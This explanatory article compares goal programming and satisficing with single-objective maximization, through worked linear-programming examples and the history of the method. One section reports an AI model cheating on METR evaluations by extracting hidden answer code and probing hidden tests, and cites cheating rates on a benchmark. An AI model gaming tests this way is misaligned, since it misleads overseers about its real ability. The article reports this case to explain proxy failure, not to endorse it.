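# Goal programming and satisficing as alternatives to maximizing a single objective

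## What maximizing a single measure does

Goal programming and satisficing start from a level that counts as good enough, whereas most formal methods of choice look for the plan that makes one quantity as large as possible. Goal programming belongs to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning factories, fleets and budgets. Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson introduced it in 1955 as a way to find the plan that comes closest to a set of targets. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's rule that people and organizations that cannot compare every option should take the first one they find that is good enough. AI safety researchers have since proposed methods with a related aim for agents that might otherwise push an imperfect objective to its extreme.

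An objective is the quantity that a decision rule maximizes or minimizes, such as profit, cost or the number of tests passed. It is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the two can diverge. For example, the hours that people spend on a video site are a proxy for how much they value the videos. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places this problem in the literature on Goodhart's law, which concerns how optimizing a proxy can lead away from the intended goal. Things other than the objective can also be proxies. In AI development, according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the chosen task is a proxy for some real-world problem, and test data are a proxy for the conditions in which people will use the system.

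### A plant with one objective

A hard constraint is a limit that no plan may break. The feasible set contains every plan that satisfies all the hard constraints. A problem is a linear program if its objective and constraints are all linear, meaning that each extra unit adds the same amount however many came before it.

Take an invented plant that makes x units of product A and y units of product B. Neither can be negative. Each unit of A needs two machine hours and each unit of B needs one, and the plant has 100 hours. Both products need one unit of material, of which there are 80. The constraints are therefore:

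- machine hours: 2x + y ≤ 100
- material: x + y ≤ 80

Profit is 6x + 4y, and emissions are x + 3y. The managers know both formulas, but their objective is profit alone. They do not know that the equipment starts to fail above 90 machine hours, so their model omits the resulting breakdown costs, which are 10 for each further hour, in the same money as profit.

On a graph with x on one axis and y on the other, the feasible set is a four-sided figure. Its corners are these:

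| Plan (x, y) | Profit in the model | Emissions | Machine hours | Omitted breakdown cost | Profit after that cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (50, 0) | 300 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| (20, 60) | 360 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 260 |
| (0, 80) | 320 | 240 | 80 | 0 | 320 |

The profit-maximizing plan is (20, 60), with a profit of 360. It uses all the machine hours and material, emits 200, and results in a breakdown cost of 100 that the calculation leaves out.

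Comparing the four corners is enough to establish this, although the feasible set contains infinitely many plans. Any plan inside the figure leaves room to make a little more of both products, which would raise profit, so no interior plan is best. Along an edge, profit changes at a constant rate, which may be zero, so at least one of the corners at its ends is as good as any point between them.

The same argument has an algebraic form. Every plan in a bounded feasible set of this kind is a weighted average of the corners. Because profit is linear, the plan's profit is the same weighted average of the corners' profits, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. For instance, the plan (10, 70) is halfway between (20, 60) and (0, 80), and its profit of 340 is halfway between 360 and 320.

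This guarantees that some corner is optimal when an optimum exists and the feasible set has corners, but other plans may tie with it. If A and B earned the same profit per unit, every plan on the edge between (0, 80) and (20, 60) would earn the same total profit.

Corner solutions also respond abruptly to changes. The plan (20, 60) stays optimal as long as a unit of A earns between one and two times as much as a unit of B, so profit on A can rise from 6 to nearly 8 without changing the plan. If it rises to 9, the best plan is (50, 0), which earns 450 compared with 420 for the old plan, and the plant stops making B.

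### Neglected measures and omitted ones

Two separate things have gone wrong at (20, 60).

The managers can compute emissions for any plan, but emissions are neglected because the objective gives them no weight. The plant can earn a profit of 300 with emissions as low as 50 by making only A. Raising profit from 300 to 360 means replacing A with B, which adds 150 to emissions, so the last sixth of the profit accounts for three quarters of the emissions.

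The plan (20, 60) still meets the standard that economists usually apply first, Pareto efficiency. A plan is Pareto efficient if no other feasible plan improves one listed measure without making another worse. When the listed measures are profit and emissions, (20, 60) is efficient because every other plan earns less. The plan (50, 0) is also efficient, and so is closing the plant, because (0, 0) has the lowest emissions. The plan (0, 80) is not efficient, because (20, 60) has higher profit and lower emissions. Pareto efficiency rules out plans that are wasteful on the listed measures, but it does not determine how much profit a cut in emissions is worth.

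The breakdown cost is an omitted quantity, missing from the model although nobody decided that it mattered less than profit. The plan that maximizes profit raises this cost to 100, the highest value that any feasible plan can produce. Moving from (10, 70) to (20, 60) replaces ten units of B with ten units of A, which raises profit by 20 and machine time from 90 hours to 100. Each of those ten extra hours adds 2 in profit and 10 in breakdown cost, but the model includes only the profit, so the plan uses them all.

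Fixing one of these faults does not fix the other. If the managers learn of the breakdown cost and subtract it from profit, the best plan becomes (10, 70). Profit after breakdowns rises from 260 to 340, but emissions also rise from 200 to 220. If they instead cap emissions at 50 and still know nothing about breakdowns, the best plan is (50, 0), which runs the machines for the full 100 hours and incurs the full breakdown cost.

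A plan can also be Pareto efficient on the listed measures but wasteful once an omitted cost is counted. The plan (15, 60) makes five fewer units of A than the profit-maximizing plan, (20, 60). It uses 90 hours, earns 330 with no breakdowns, and emits 195. Once profit includes the breakdown cost, (15, 60) beats (20, 60) on both profit and emissions.

The managers can set a target for emissions, but not for a cost that nobody has noticed.

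### How far omitted quantities go to extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known short statement of the omission problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, he wrote, optimizing it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

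*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, connects Russell's remark with the corner theorem of linear programming. The word "often" in the remark is important because the theorem puts the plan at a corner but does not put every other quantity at its own maximum or minimum. At (20, 60), for example, emissions are 200, but the plant could emit 240.

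*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which maximizing a proxy does lead to an extreme outcome. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum.

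To prove this, suppose that in the final state an attribute missing from the proxy were still above its floor. The machine could then reduce that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the value of a state is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If none of the amounts can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which starts from a state with high diversity and well-being, total value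 rises at first and then falls as the optimization continues.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching the floor need not be a disaster. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, if keeping a person's overall utility above a given level requires every attribute to stay within finite bounds, then optimizing any incomplete proxy can push that utility arbitrarily low, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough.

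The plant fits this result in its spare machine time, a missing attribute that competes directly with profit and that the best plan reduces to zero. Emissions do not fit, because permission to emit more at (20, 60) would not earn the plant anything. The damage from breakdowns is also limited, because the hard constraint stops the machines at 100 hours. Suppose they could run for 160 hours, with failures still beginning at 90. The profit-maximizing plan would then be 80 units of A, with a profit of 480 and a breakdown cost of 700. The plant would lose 220 overall, whereas under the 100-hour limit breakdowns only waste part of its profit.

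*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, questions Russell's claim on other grounds. It argues that an optimizer would choose extreme values only if it knew its environment perfectly, which it will not. This is a good point about risks to the objective itself. A manager who suspects that long machine hours might cut profit has a reason to limit them. But if the loss falls on something outside the objective, uncertainty about its size does not change the ranking of plans, so it gives the optimizer no reason for caution.

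*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises a different doubt. It accepts that Russell's claim is likely to hold when maximizing pushes variables to values that would not otherwise occur, but suggests that the claim might not hold when variables only have to reach plausible values. People who set targets instead of maximizing hope for something similar.

### A test score that came apart from ability

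In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon it had tried to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person about two hours.

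GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup.

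The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores those attempts. Counting them as failures, the standard method, gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

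This case resembles the breakdown cost more than the emissions. Passing the hidden tests was a proxy for doing the task, and the automatic score had no term for how the model passed them. Marking cheating attempts as failures adds that term, but only for the cheating that evaluators detect.

The evidence does not establish that every AI system with a score to reach will cheat. Models differ widely, and METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

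### What a target leaves open

Suppose the plant's managers aim for a profit of 330 instead of maximizing it. The plan (15, 60) now qualifies, so the plant need not use its last ten machine hours. But (20, 60) also qualifies, despite its breakdowns, and the target alone gives no reason to prefer either plan. If the managers had aimed for 400, no feasible plan would qualify, and they would need some way to choose among plans that all fall short.

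Any method that uses targets therefore has to specify what to do below the target and what to do once the target is met. Goal programming adds up shortfalls and overshoots, which it records in deviation variables, while Simon's searcher keeps looking for an option that meets the aspiration level, his term for a target. Once the target is met, a method can stop, keep improving the same measure, or turn to another one.

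## How goal programming turns targets into a linear program

Goal programming began in the early 1950s, when Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson were working on a formula for executive pay in a division of General Electric, as González-Pachón and Romero (2010) recount in *Goal Programming*. The formula had to come close to a set of observed salaries. It also had to fit the company's hierarchy and management's other policies, Charnes and Cooper (1975) recalled in *Goal programming and constrained regression*. One rule might be that nobody earns less than the people who report to them.

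Regression, the usual way to fit a formula to data, chooses the formula's coefficients so that the predictions come as close as possible to the observed values. The standard version, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. When the fit must also obey rules about hierarchy, least squares becomes a quadratic program, which González-Pachón and Romero say nobody could solve in the mid-1950s. Linear programs could be solved then, and Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955), in *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, offered a linear programming method for cases where least squares is "difficult or impossible to apply". Their method minimizes the sum of the absolute errors and enforces the rules as hard constraints.

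The choice of error measure affects the answer. Suppose three executives earn 40, 50 and 120, and the formula predicts the same salary for all three. Least squares gives the mean, 70. Minimizing the sum of absolute errors gives the median, 50, because moving away from 50 in either direction takes the prediction further from two of the salaries and closer to only one. Minimizing the largest error gives 80, halfway between the extremes. López Ospina and López Ospina, in *Modelos de optimización por metas para el cálculo de estimadores en regresión*, write median and minimax regression as goal programs, along with quantile regression, which penalizes errors in one direction more than errors in the other.

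Planning can use the same mathematics as regression, with targets in place of the observed salaries and an unknown plan in place of the unknown coefficients. In *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) dated the idea to about 1952 and the name to about 1961, when they used it in an appendix to their textbook on linear programming. They wrote that the method took almost another ten years to come into wide use.

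### Two variables in place of an absolute value

Let f be a plan's value on some measure, such as profit, and let g be the target. The plan misses the target by |f − g|. This function is not linear, because its graph bends at f = g, so a linear program cannot minimize it directly.

The remedy is to introduce two deviation variables, n for the shortfall and p for the overshoot. Neither can be negative, and they satisfy

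- f + n − p = g

The program then minimizes n + p.

If profit is 312 and the target is 320, the equation requires n − p = 8. The pair n = 8, p = 0 satisfies it, but so does n = 10, p = 2, which would mean that the plan both falls short of the target and overshoots it. The second pair has a higher total, 12 compared with 8. Whenever n and p are both positive, subtracting the smaller from each lowers n + p but leaves n − p unchanged, so the equation still holds. An optimum therefore never has both variables positive. One of them is zero, the other equals the size of the miss, and n + p equals |f − g|.

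Every plan has a suitable pair, which the following formulas give:

- n = ½(|g − f| + (g − f))
- p = ½(|g − f| − (g − f))

Adding the two lines gives n + p = |g − f|, and subtracting the second from the first gives the goal equation again, n − p = g − f. Charnes and Cooper point out that the solver need not enforce the nonlinear condition n × p = 0, because it only has to hold at the optimum, where it holds automatically.

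The same substitution is still used in regression. *Linear Regression with Various Criteria*, an example in the GAMS modelling system's library, uses positive and negative deviations because most nonlinear solvers cannot handle absolute values reliably.

Unlike a hard constraint, a target removes no plans from the feasible set, because the deviation variables n and p in its goal equation can absorb any gap between the plan and the target. Too many hard constraints can leave the feasible set empty, but targets that no plan can meet still lead to a solution, as long as some plan satisfies the hard constraints.

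### One-sided and two-sided goals

A weighted goal program gives each deviation its own price. With several goals, numbered by i, it minimizes the sum of

- aᵢnᵢ + bᵢpᵢ

where aᵢ is the penalty per unit of shortfall and bᵢ the penalty per unit of overshoot. Neither can be negative. The argument that n and p are never both positive still works if only one of the two penalties is positive, because subtracting from both variables still lowers the total.

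A goal is two-sided if both penalties are positive. The pay formula had two-sided goals, since overpredicting a salary is as much an error as underpredicting it. A goal is one-sided if one penalty is zero. It is natural to penalize only shortfall for profit and only overshoot for emissions. With a profit target of 320, a profit of 400 then adds no penalty, and neither does a profit of exactly 320. Because the extra 80 isn't rewarded, goal programming can select a plan that another plan beats on every measure.

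The example in the 1961 appendix, which González-Pachón and Romero reproduce, shows how much the distinction matters. It concerns loading machines with amounts x₁ and x₂ of two products. The hard limits are 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12 and 5x₁ ≤ 10, and the other requirements are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 8 and −x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4. No plan satisfies all four, because the first limit keeps x₁ + x₂ at 6 or below. Charnes and Cooper kept the limits as constraints and turned the requirements into goals.

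González-Pachón and Romero first write the goals with absolute values, which makes them two-sided: overshooting a target is penalized as well as falling short. The optimum is then x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 4.8, which falls 2.4 short of the first target of 8 and meets the second target of 4 exactly. But the linear program they derive from this minimizes only the two shortfalls, and its optimum is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6. The first goal now falls short by only 2, and the second overshoots by 2 at no penalty. The original requirements were both of the form "at least", so the one-sided version matches them. The two-sided version leaves a larger shortfall on the first goal because it penalizes exceeding the second goal's minimum.

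Data envelopment analysis compares the past efficiency of units such as bank branches, whereas goal programming plans future performance. One version of data envelopment analysis nevertheless has the same structure as a goal program with only one-sided deviations, according to *Origins, uses of, and relations between goal programming and data envelopment analysis* (2005).

### The plant with two conflicting targets

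Now suppose that the managers of the plant in the previous section want a profit of at least 320 and emissions of at most 80. Both goals are one-sided. Writing n₁ for the profit shortfall and p₂ for the emissions overshoot, and giving them weights a and b, the program is to minimize an₁ + bp₂ subject to:

- profit goal: 6x + 4y + n₁ − p₁ = 320
- emissions goal: x + 3y + n₂ − p₂ = 80
- machine hours: 2x + y ≤ 100
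- material: x + y ≤ 80
- no variable below zero

The machine hours make the two targets incompatible. For any plan, five times the profit minus twice the emissions comes to 28x + 14y, which is 14 times the machine hours and so cannot exceed 1,400. A plan that met both targets would need at least 5 × 320 − 2 × 80 = 1,440. The plant therefore has to accept misses that make up the missing 40:

- 5n₁ + 2p₂ ≥ 40

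Under this inequality, the plant cannot meet both targets. It can meet the emissions target and fall 8 units short on profit, meet the profit target and exceed the emissions target by 20 units, or miss both by smaller amounts. Each unit of profit it recovers adds 2.5 units of emissions.

Three plans are enough to compare the different rules:

| Plan (x, y) | Profit | Emissions | Profit shortfall | Emissions overshoot | Sum, equal weights | Sum, profit weighted 3 | Larger miss |
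|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (44, 12) | 312 | 80 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 24 | 8 |
| (42.9, 14.3) | 314.3 | 85.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 | 22.9 | 5.7 |
| (40, 20) | 320 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With equal weights, the best plan is (44, 12), because 8 units of missing profit add less to the total penalty than 20 units of excess emissions. If a unit of missing profit counts three times as much as a unit of excess emissions, the best plan is (40, 20). At a weight of 2.5, the two plans tie with each other and with every plan between them. If the managers gradually raise the weight on profit from 1, the best plan therefore stays at (44, 12) until the weight reaches 2.5, and above that it is (40, 20).

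The profit-maximizing plant showed the same abrupt behavior for the same reason. Both (44, 12) and (40, 20) are corners of the enlarged feasible set that goal programming creates by adding four deviation variables. In the original feasible set, each plan lies partway along the edge for machine hours, where the line for one of the targets crosses it, so neither is a corner there.

Both plans, and every plan between them, also use all 100 machine hours. The breakdown cost that the managers' model omits is therefore 100, as it was when they maximized profit. When the plant cannot meet the targets, minimizing the deviations can use up an unpriced resource as fully as maximizing profit does.

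Equal weights can favor one goal over another because the solution depends on the units in which deviations are measured. González-Pachón and Romero compare adding raw deviations to adding "kilos of potatoes and pints of beer". If the plant recorded its emissions in a unit three times as large, every emissions overshoot would be a third of its former number, and equal weights would give (40, 20), even though nothing about the plant had changed.

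They suggest dividing each deviation by its target, which turns it into a percentage. Missing the profit target by 8 is a miss of 2.5%, and missing the emissions target by 20 is a miss of 25%, so equal weights on percentages give (44, 12) whatever the units. This still involves a judgment, because dividing by 320 and 80 makes a unit of emissions count four times as much as a unit of profit, and the managers may not think it should. The method also fails for a target of zero, such as no accidents.

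### Ranking the goals

Some managers will refuse to say how much profit would make up for a given amount of emissions. The preemptive form of goal programming, also called lexicographic, lets them rank the goals instead. No gain on a lower goal can then offset a loss on a higher one.

Charnes and Cooper express this with weights M₁, M₂ and so on, where M₁ is so much larger than M₂ that no real number can multiply M₂ up to M₁. These are not ordinary numbers, since for any two positive real numbers, some multiple of the smaller exceeds the larger. This is called the Archimedean property, which is why FICO's *Goal Programming*, part of a solver manual, calls the ordinary weighted model Archimedean.

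A solver can avoid such weights by working through the ranking one level at a time. If emissions come first, it first minimizes the emissions overshoot alone. The minimum is zero, and many plans achieve it, including closing the plant. The solver then adds a constraint that keeps the overshoot at zero and minimizes the profit shortfall among the remaining plans. The smallest shortfall is 8, at (44, 12). If profit comes first, the first step keeps only plans that earn at least 320, and the second finds the one with the lowest emissions, (40, 20).

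The weighted program gave the same two plans. In this plant, any weight on profit above 2.5 has the same effect as ranking profit first, so the weight does not have to be infinitely large. But the 2.5 threshold depends on the details of the plant, and managers who rank their goals do not need to know it.

The two forms can be combined by giving several weighted goals the same rank. Charnes and Cooper also describe a stricter kind of priority that constrains the deviations directly. For example, the managers could require that the profit shortfall never exceed the emissions overshoot. With equal weights, that constraint moves the plant from (44, 12) to the middle plan in the table, where the shortfall and overshoot are equal.

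### Minimizing the worst miss

The minimax form reaches that middle plan directly. It adds a variable, D, requires every weighted deviation to be at most D, and minimizes D, which makes the largest weighted deviation as small as possible. Since these requirements are linear, the problem remains a linear program. The minimax form is also called Chebyshev goal programming, after the Chebyshev metric, which measures the distance between two points by their largest difference on any coordinate.

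For the plant with equal weights, setting both misses to D in the inequality above gives 7D ≥ 40, so the smallest possible D is 40/7, or about 5.7. The resulting plan is about (42.9, 14.3), with a profit of 314.3 and emissions of 85.7, so it meets neither target.

Whether that is a good outcome depends on why the managers chose the targets. If 80 is a legal limit on emissions, a plan that exceeds it by 5.7 may be worse than one that meets it and earns slightly less. Minimax makes more sense where the goals belong to different people. Charnes and Cooper thought it had a natural appeal for problems of equity, and mentioned its use in an index of equal employment opportunity and in a model for dividing state funds among educational institutions.

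González-Pachón and Romero describe the weighted and minimax forms as opposite poles. The weighted form gives the best total but can be very lopsided, while the minimax form gives the most balanced result but sometimes a poor total. They therefore combine the two by minimizing λ times the weighted sum plus (1 − λ) times the largest deviation, where λ is between 0 and 1. They say this can produce intermediate plans "if they exist", but in the plant there are none. With equal weights, any λ below 0.4 gives the minimax plan, any λ above 0.4 gives (44, 12), and the two plans tie at 0.4.

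Charnes and Cooper also use the minimax form for targets on ratios, such as emissions per unit of output. A ratio is not linear, but if its denominator is always positive, multiplying through by the denominator turns "the ratio is within D of its target" into a condition that is linear for any fixed D. Their procedure fixes a trial D and solves a linear program to find how much slack the conditions leave. If the conditions cannot all hold, D was too small. If they hold with slack, the largest deviation from a target in that solution becomes the next trial D, and the process repeats until no slack is left.

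### Recruiting for the Navy

The US Navy's Office of Civilian Manpower Management used goal programming to plan recruitment. Charnes and Cooper's 1975 report includes a small example adapted from that work, and Charnes, Cooper and colleagues explain its numbers in *Explicit Solutions in Convex Goal Programming* (1974). In the example, the Navy recruits two types of staff in each of two periods. The first type costs $15,000 a year per person and the second $13,000. The budgets are $3 million for the first period and $4 million for the second. The program minimizes the sum of the four absolute deviations from the recruitment targets.

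| Period and type | Target | Minimum | Salary (thousands) | Solution | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Period 1, first type | 30 | 0 | 15 | 26.7 | 3.3 |
| Period 1, second type | 200 | 0 | 13 | 200 | 0 |
| Period 2, first type | 70 | 44 | 15 | 44 | 26 |
| Period 2, second type | 300 | 143 | 13 | 256.9 | 43.1 |

The goals are two-sided, but recruiting above a target never helps, because cutting the excess reduces the deviation and frees some of the budget. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues prove this as a general lemma. It applies here because spending less on one kind of staff can never break a budget limit. It would fail if some constraint required more of one kind to allow more of another. Without overshoot, each |x − g| equals g − x, so minimizing the total deviation is the same as recruiting as many people as possible up to the targets. Each period has its own budget, so the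 problem also splits into two.

Meeting both targets in the first period would cost 30 × 15 + 200 × 13 = 3,050, which is 50 over budget. Cutting recruits of the first type, who are more expensive, saves the 50 with the smallest reduction in people. The plan then has 50/15, or about 3.3, fewer recruits of that type, leaving about 26.7.

In the second period, meeting the targets would cost 4,950, so the plan has to save 950. It again cuts the first type before the second, but the minimum of 44 limits that cut to 26 people, which saves 390. The remaining 560 has to come from the second type, which falls by about 43.1 to 256.9. The 1975 report rounds this to 257.

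The rounding shows a limitation of linear programs, which allow fractions of a person. Recruiting 257 people of the second type with 44 of the first would cost 4,001, just over the budget. A whole-number plan would have to stop at 256, or the program would have to require integer variables, which makes it harder to solve. The example also assumes that salaries and budgets are known in advance. Charnes and Cooper developed a separate method, chance constraints, for limits that only have to hold with a stated probability, according to a profile of Cooper by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

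The second-period result follows from the equal weights. Because a missing recruit of either type counts the same, the plan cuts the expensive type to its minimum. It misses that target by 37%, compared with 14% for the cheaper type. If the Navy measured each shortfall as a percentage of its target, the plan would cut the cheaper type first, recruiting all 70 of the expensive type and about 227 of the cheaper one. The total shortfall would rise from 69 people to about 73, but the larger miss would fall from 37% to 24%. The mathematics doesn't determine which plan is better for the Navy.

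### When a range is good enough

Sometimes a single number is too precise for what people want. Goal interval programming replaces the target with a range and penalizes only values outside it. For a measure x and a range from 20 to 40, the program uses two goal equations:

- x + n₁ − p₁ = 20
- x + n₂ − p₂ = 40

It then minimizes n₁ + p₂, the amount by which x falls below 20 or rises above 40. For any x in between, both are zero.

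The range comes from a Coast Guard program to protect the marine environment, which Charnes and Cooper describe. Here x is the percentage of oil transfers between vessels and shore facilities that the Coast Guard monitors, and the managers' goal interval ran from 20% to 40%. A penalty made of straight segments approximated an assumed curve relating monitoring to spills, measured as the volume of oil spilled divided by the volume transferred. The segments also reflected the managers' judgments and preferences, and their confidence in the curve at different levels of monitoring. The penalty inside the interval did not have to be zero, since some oil is spilled even at the best level of monitoring.

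A penalty with several segments can still lead to a linear program. Charnes and Cooper show that any continuous function made of straight segments equals a sum of absolute values, one for each bend, plus a linear term. The coefficient at each bend is half the change in slope there. In the simple case where the penalty rises by 1 for every percentage point outside the range, the slope goes from −1 to 0 at 20 and from 0 to 1 at 40, so the penalty is

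- ½|x − 20| + ½|x − 40| − 10

At x = 30 the expression is 5 + 5 − 10 = 0, and at x = 60 it is 20 + 10 − 10 = 20. A pair of deviation variables then replaces each absolute value, as before.

The substitution works only if the slopes never decrease from left to right. If managers feel that missing a target by more hardly matters once it is badly missed, the penalty flattens out far from the target. The slope then falls at the bend where the flattening starts, so that bend's coefficient is negative. Raising n and p together would lower the total without limit, so the argument that one of them must be zero fails, and such a penalty needs a different method.

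The slopes also affect the trade-offs between goals. A goal gets more weight on a steep segment, far from its range, than on a shallow one close to it, so the weight of monitoring relative to another program can change along the curve. Between 20% and 40% the weight is zero, so if monitoring shares a budget with another program that is short of money, the optimal plan cuts monitoring as far as 20% before leaving any avoidable shortfall in the other program.

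## When targets are too low, too high or wrongly ranked

The plant could almost reach a profit of 320 with emissions of 80, so the goal program stayed close to both targets. Easier or harder targets can lead to much worse plans. Operations researchers argued at length over these weaknesses, in papers such as Zeleny's *The pros and cons of goal programming* (1981) and Hannan's *An assessment of some criticisms of goal programming* (1985). Hannan set out to judge how severe the weaknesses are and when the method is easiest to defend.

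### Targets that are too low

Suppose the managers ask for a profit of at least 240 and emissions of at most 80. The plan (30, 15) earns 240 and emits 75, so its total penalty is zero, the lowest possible. But (50, 0) earns 300 and emits 50, which is better on both measures. Its penalty is also zero, so the program ranks the two plans equally.

They tie with every other plan in the region with corners at (40, 0), (50, 0), (44, 12) and about (28.6, 17.1). A solver will return one of these plans based on its algorithm, not on the managers' preferences.

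Ogryczak (1994), in *A Goal Programming model of the reference point method*, compared the standard methods on a small problem with two quantities to minimize, x₁ and x₂. The constraints are 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 30, x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 3, and the efficient plans lie on the line from (2, 6) to (6, 3). He tried eight pairs of targets, and the weighted and minimax forms each returned an inefficient plan for three of them. With targets of 5 and 5, for example, both returned (5, 5), although a plan at about (4.3, 4.3) is lower in both quantities. When he required whole numbers, the weighted form returned an inefficient plan for four pairs and the minimax form for six. In some of those cases, an efficient plan had the same penalty as the inefficient one the solver returned.

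His penalties partly caused this result. The standard programs applied a penalty of 1 for each unit above a target and 0.9 for each unit below it, even though lower values were better. Without the penalty for values below target, (5, 5) would have tied with (4.3, 4.3) instead of beating it.

### Restoring efficiency

The simplest repair holds one measure at its current level and improves the other. Starting from (30, 15), the managers can do this in two ways:

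- If they hold emissions at 75 and raise profit, they reach (45, 10), which earns 310 and uses all 100 machine hours.
- If they hold profit at 240 and cut emissions, they reach (40, 0), which emits 40 and uses 80 machine hours.

Both plans are efficient, but they are very different, not least in the machine time that causes the omitted breakdown cost.

A more general fix, which González-Pachón and Romero attribute to Masud and Hwang, adds a final priority level that maximizes the sum of the welcome deviations, such as profit above its target, while keeping the penalties at their minimum. For the plant, this gives the solution (50, 0), which exceeds the profit target by 60 and is 30 below the emissions limit.

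When all the goals are one-sided, the result is always efficient. If another plan were better on one measure and no worse on any, its penalty on each goal would be no larger. Its total penalty could not be smaller, because the total is already at its minimum. The improvement would therefore have to increase the sum of the welcome deviations, but that sum is already at its maximum, so no such plan exists.

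The extra level needs its own weights. Equal weights lead to (50, 0), but if a unit of extra profit counts more than 2.5 times as much as a unit of avoided emissions, the answer becomes (44, 12). Managers who set targets to avoid stating a trade-off therefore still have to state one. *Goal programming and pareto efficiency* (Tamiz and Jones, 1996) accordingly bases its two methods of restoring efficiency on information about preferences. It also gives ways to detect inefficiency with the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs.

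González-Pachón and Romero think the critics were "making a mountain out of a molehill", because small changes to the model can guarantee an efficient plan. That is a fair reply to the mathematical complaint, but they also report that efficient solutions in engineering design can be very unstable, so it may be sensible to set efficiency aside and look for a stable design. The plant has a mild version of this problem. Any loss of machine time makes (45, 10) impossible, whereas (30, 15) would still be possible after losing 25 hours.

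### Targets that are too high

Suppose that every goal has the form "at least". If a plan misses the target gᵢ on a measure fᵢ, its shortfall is gᵢ − fᵢ. For a plan that misses every target, the weighted sum of the shortfalls is therefore

- Σ aᵢ(gᵢ − fᵢ) = Σ aᵢgᵢ − Σ aᵢfᵢ

The first sum on the right contains only weights and targets, so it is the same for every plan. Minimizing the total shortfall is therefore the same as maximizing Σ aᵢfᵢ, a weighted sum of the measures. An "at most" goal works the same way, except that its measure enters the weighted sum with a minus sign.

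Minimizing the penalty for missed targets is equivalent to maximizing the weighted sum of the objectives if every feasible plan misses every target. In a linear program, only the plan with the lowest penalty has to miss them all. Near that plan, the penalty equals a constant minus the weighted sum, so no small change can raise the weighted sum. Because the program is linear, this means the plan also maximizes the weighted sum over all feasible plans.

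Return to the plant with an emissions target of 80 and a weight of 3 on profit. With a profit target of 320, the best plan was (40, 20), with emissions of 100. Now raise the profit target to 400, which is more than the plant can earn. For plans that miss both targets, the penalty is

- 3(400 − profit) + (emissions − 80) = 1,120 − (3 × profit − emissions)

The best plan is now (20, 60), which earns 360 and emits 200. It is the same plan the managers got by maximizing profit alone. Raising the profit target by 80 has added 40 to profit and doubled emissions, although the emissions target and both weights are unchanged. Raising the profit target again, to 4,000, would not change the plan.

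At equal weights, by contrast, a profit target of 400 gives (44, 12), which just meets the emissions target. That target still affects the result, since maximizing profit minus emissions would give (50, 0).

In the minimax form, the targets still determine where the two misses are equal, so it does not become a weighted sum. With equal weights and targets of 400 for profit and 80 for emissions, it gives a profit of about 337 and emissions of about 143.

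Whether the weighted result is a failure depends on what the weights mean. González-Pachón and Romero point out that weighted goal programming amounts to maximizing an additive utility function, which values each measure separately and sums the results. If the managers would accept three more units of emissions for each extra unit of profit, (20, 60) is the right plan for them, because the plant can gain each unit of profit for 2.5 more units of emissions. But they may have chosen the weight of 3 for shortfalls from 320, without being willing to accept that many extra emissions for every unit of profit up to 360.

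Managers can guard against this by finding out what is possible before they set targets. They can maximize each measure separately, which would show them that profit cannot exceed 360.

### Priorities that leave lower goals with no effect

Preemptive priorities can make a goal irrelevant even if its target is sensible. Suppose the managers rank the emissions target of 80 first and the profit target of 320 second, and add a third goal of making at least 30 units of B. Only the plan (44, 12) is left after the first two steps, so the plant makes 12 units of B whether the third target is 15, 30 or 300.

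The same thing happens whenever one level of the ranking has a single best plan. Every goal below that level is redundant, or, as González-Pachón and Romero put it, a mere ornament. They give three causes:

- A model with many priority levels is likely to run out of tied plans before it reaches the lowest ones.
- A very ambitious target leaves few ties, because usually only one plan comes closest to it.
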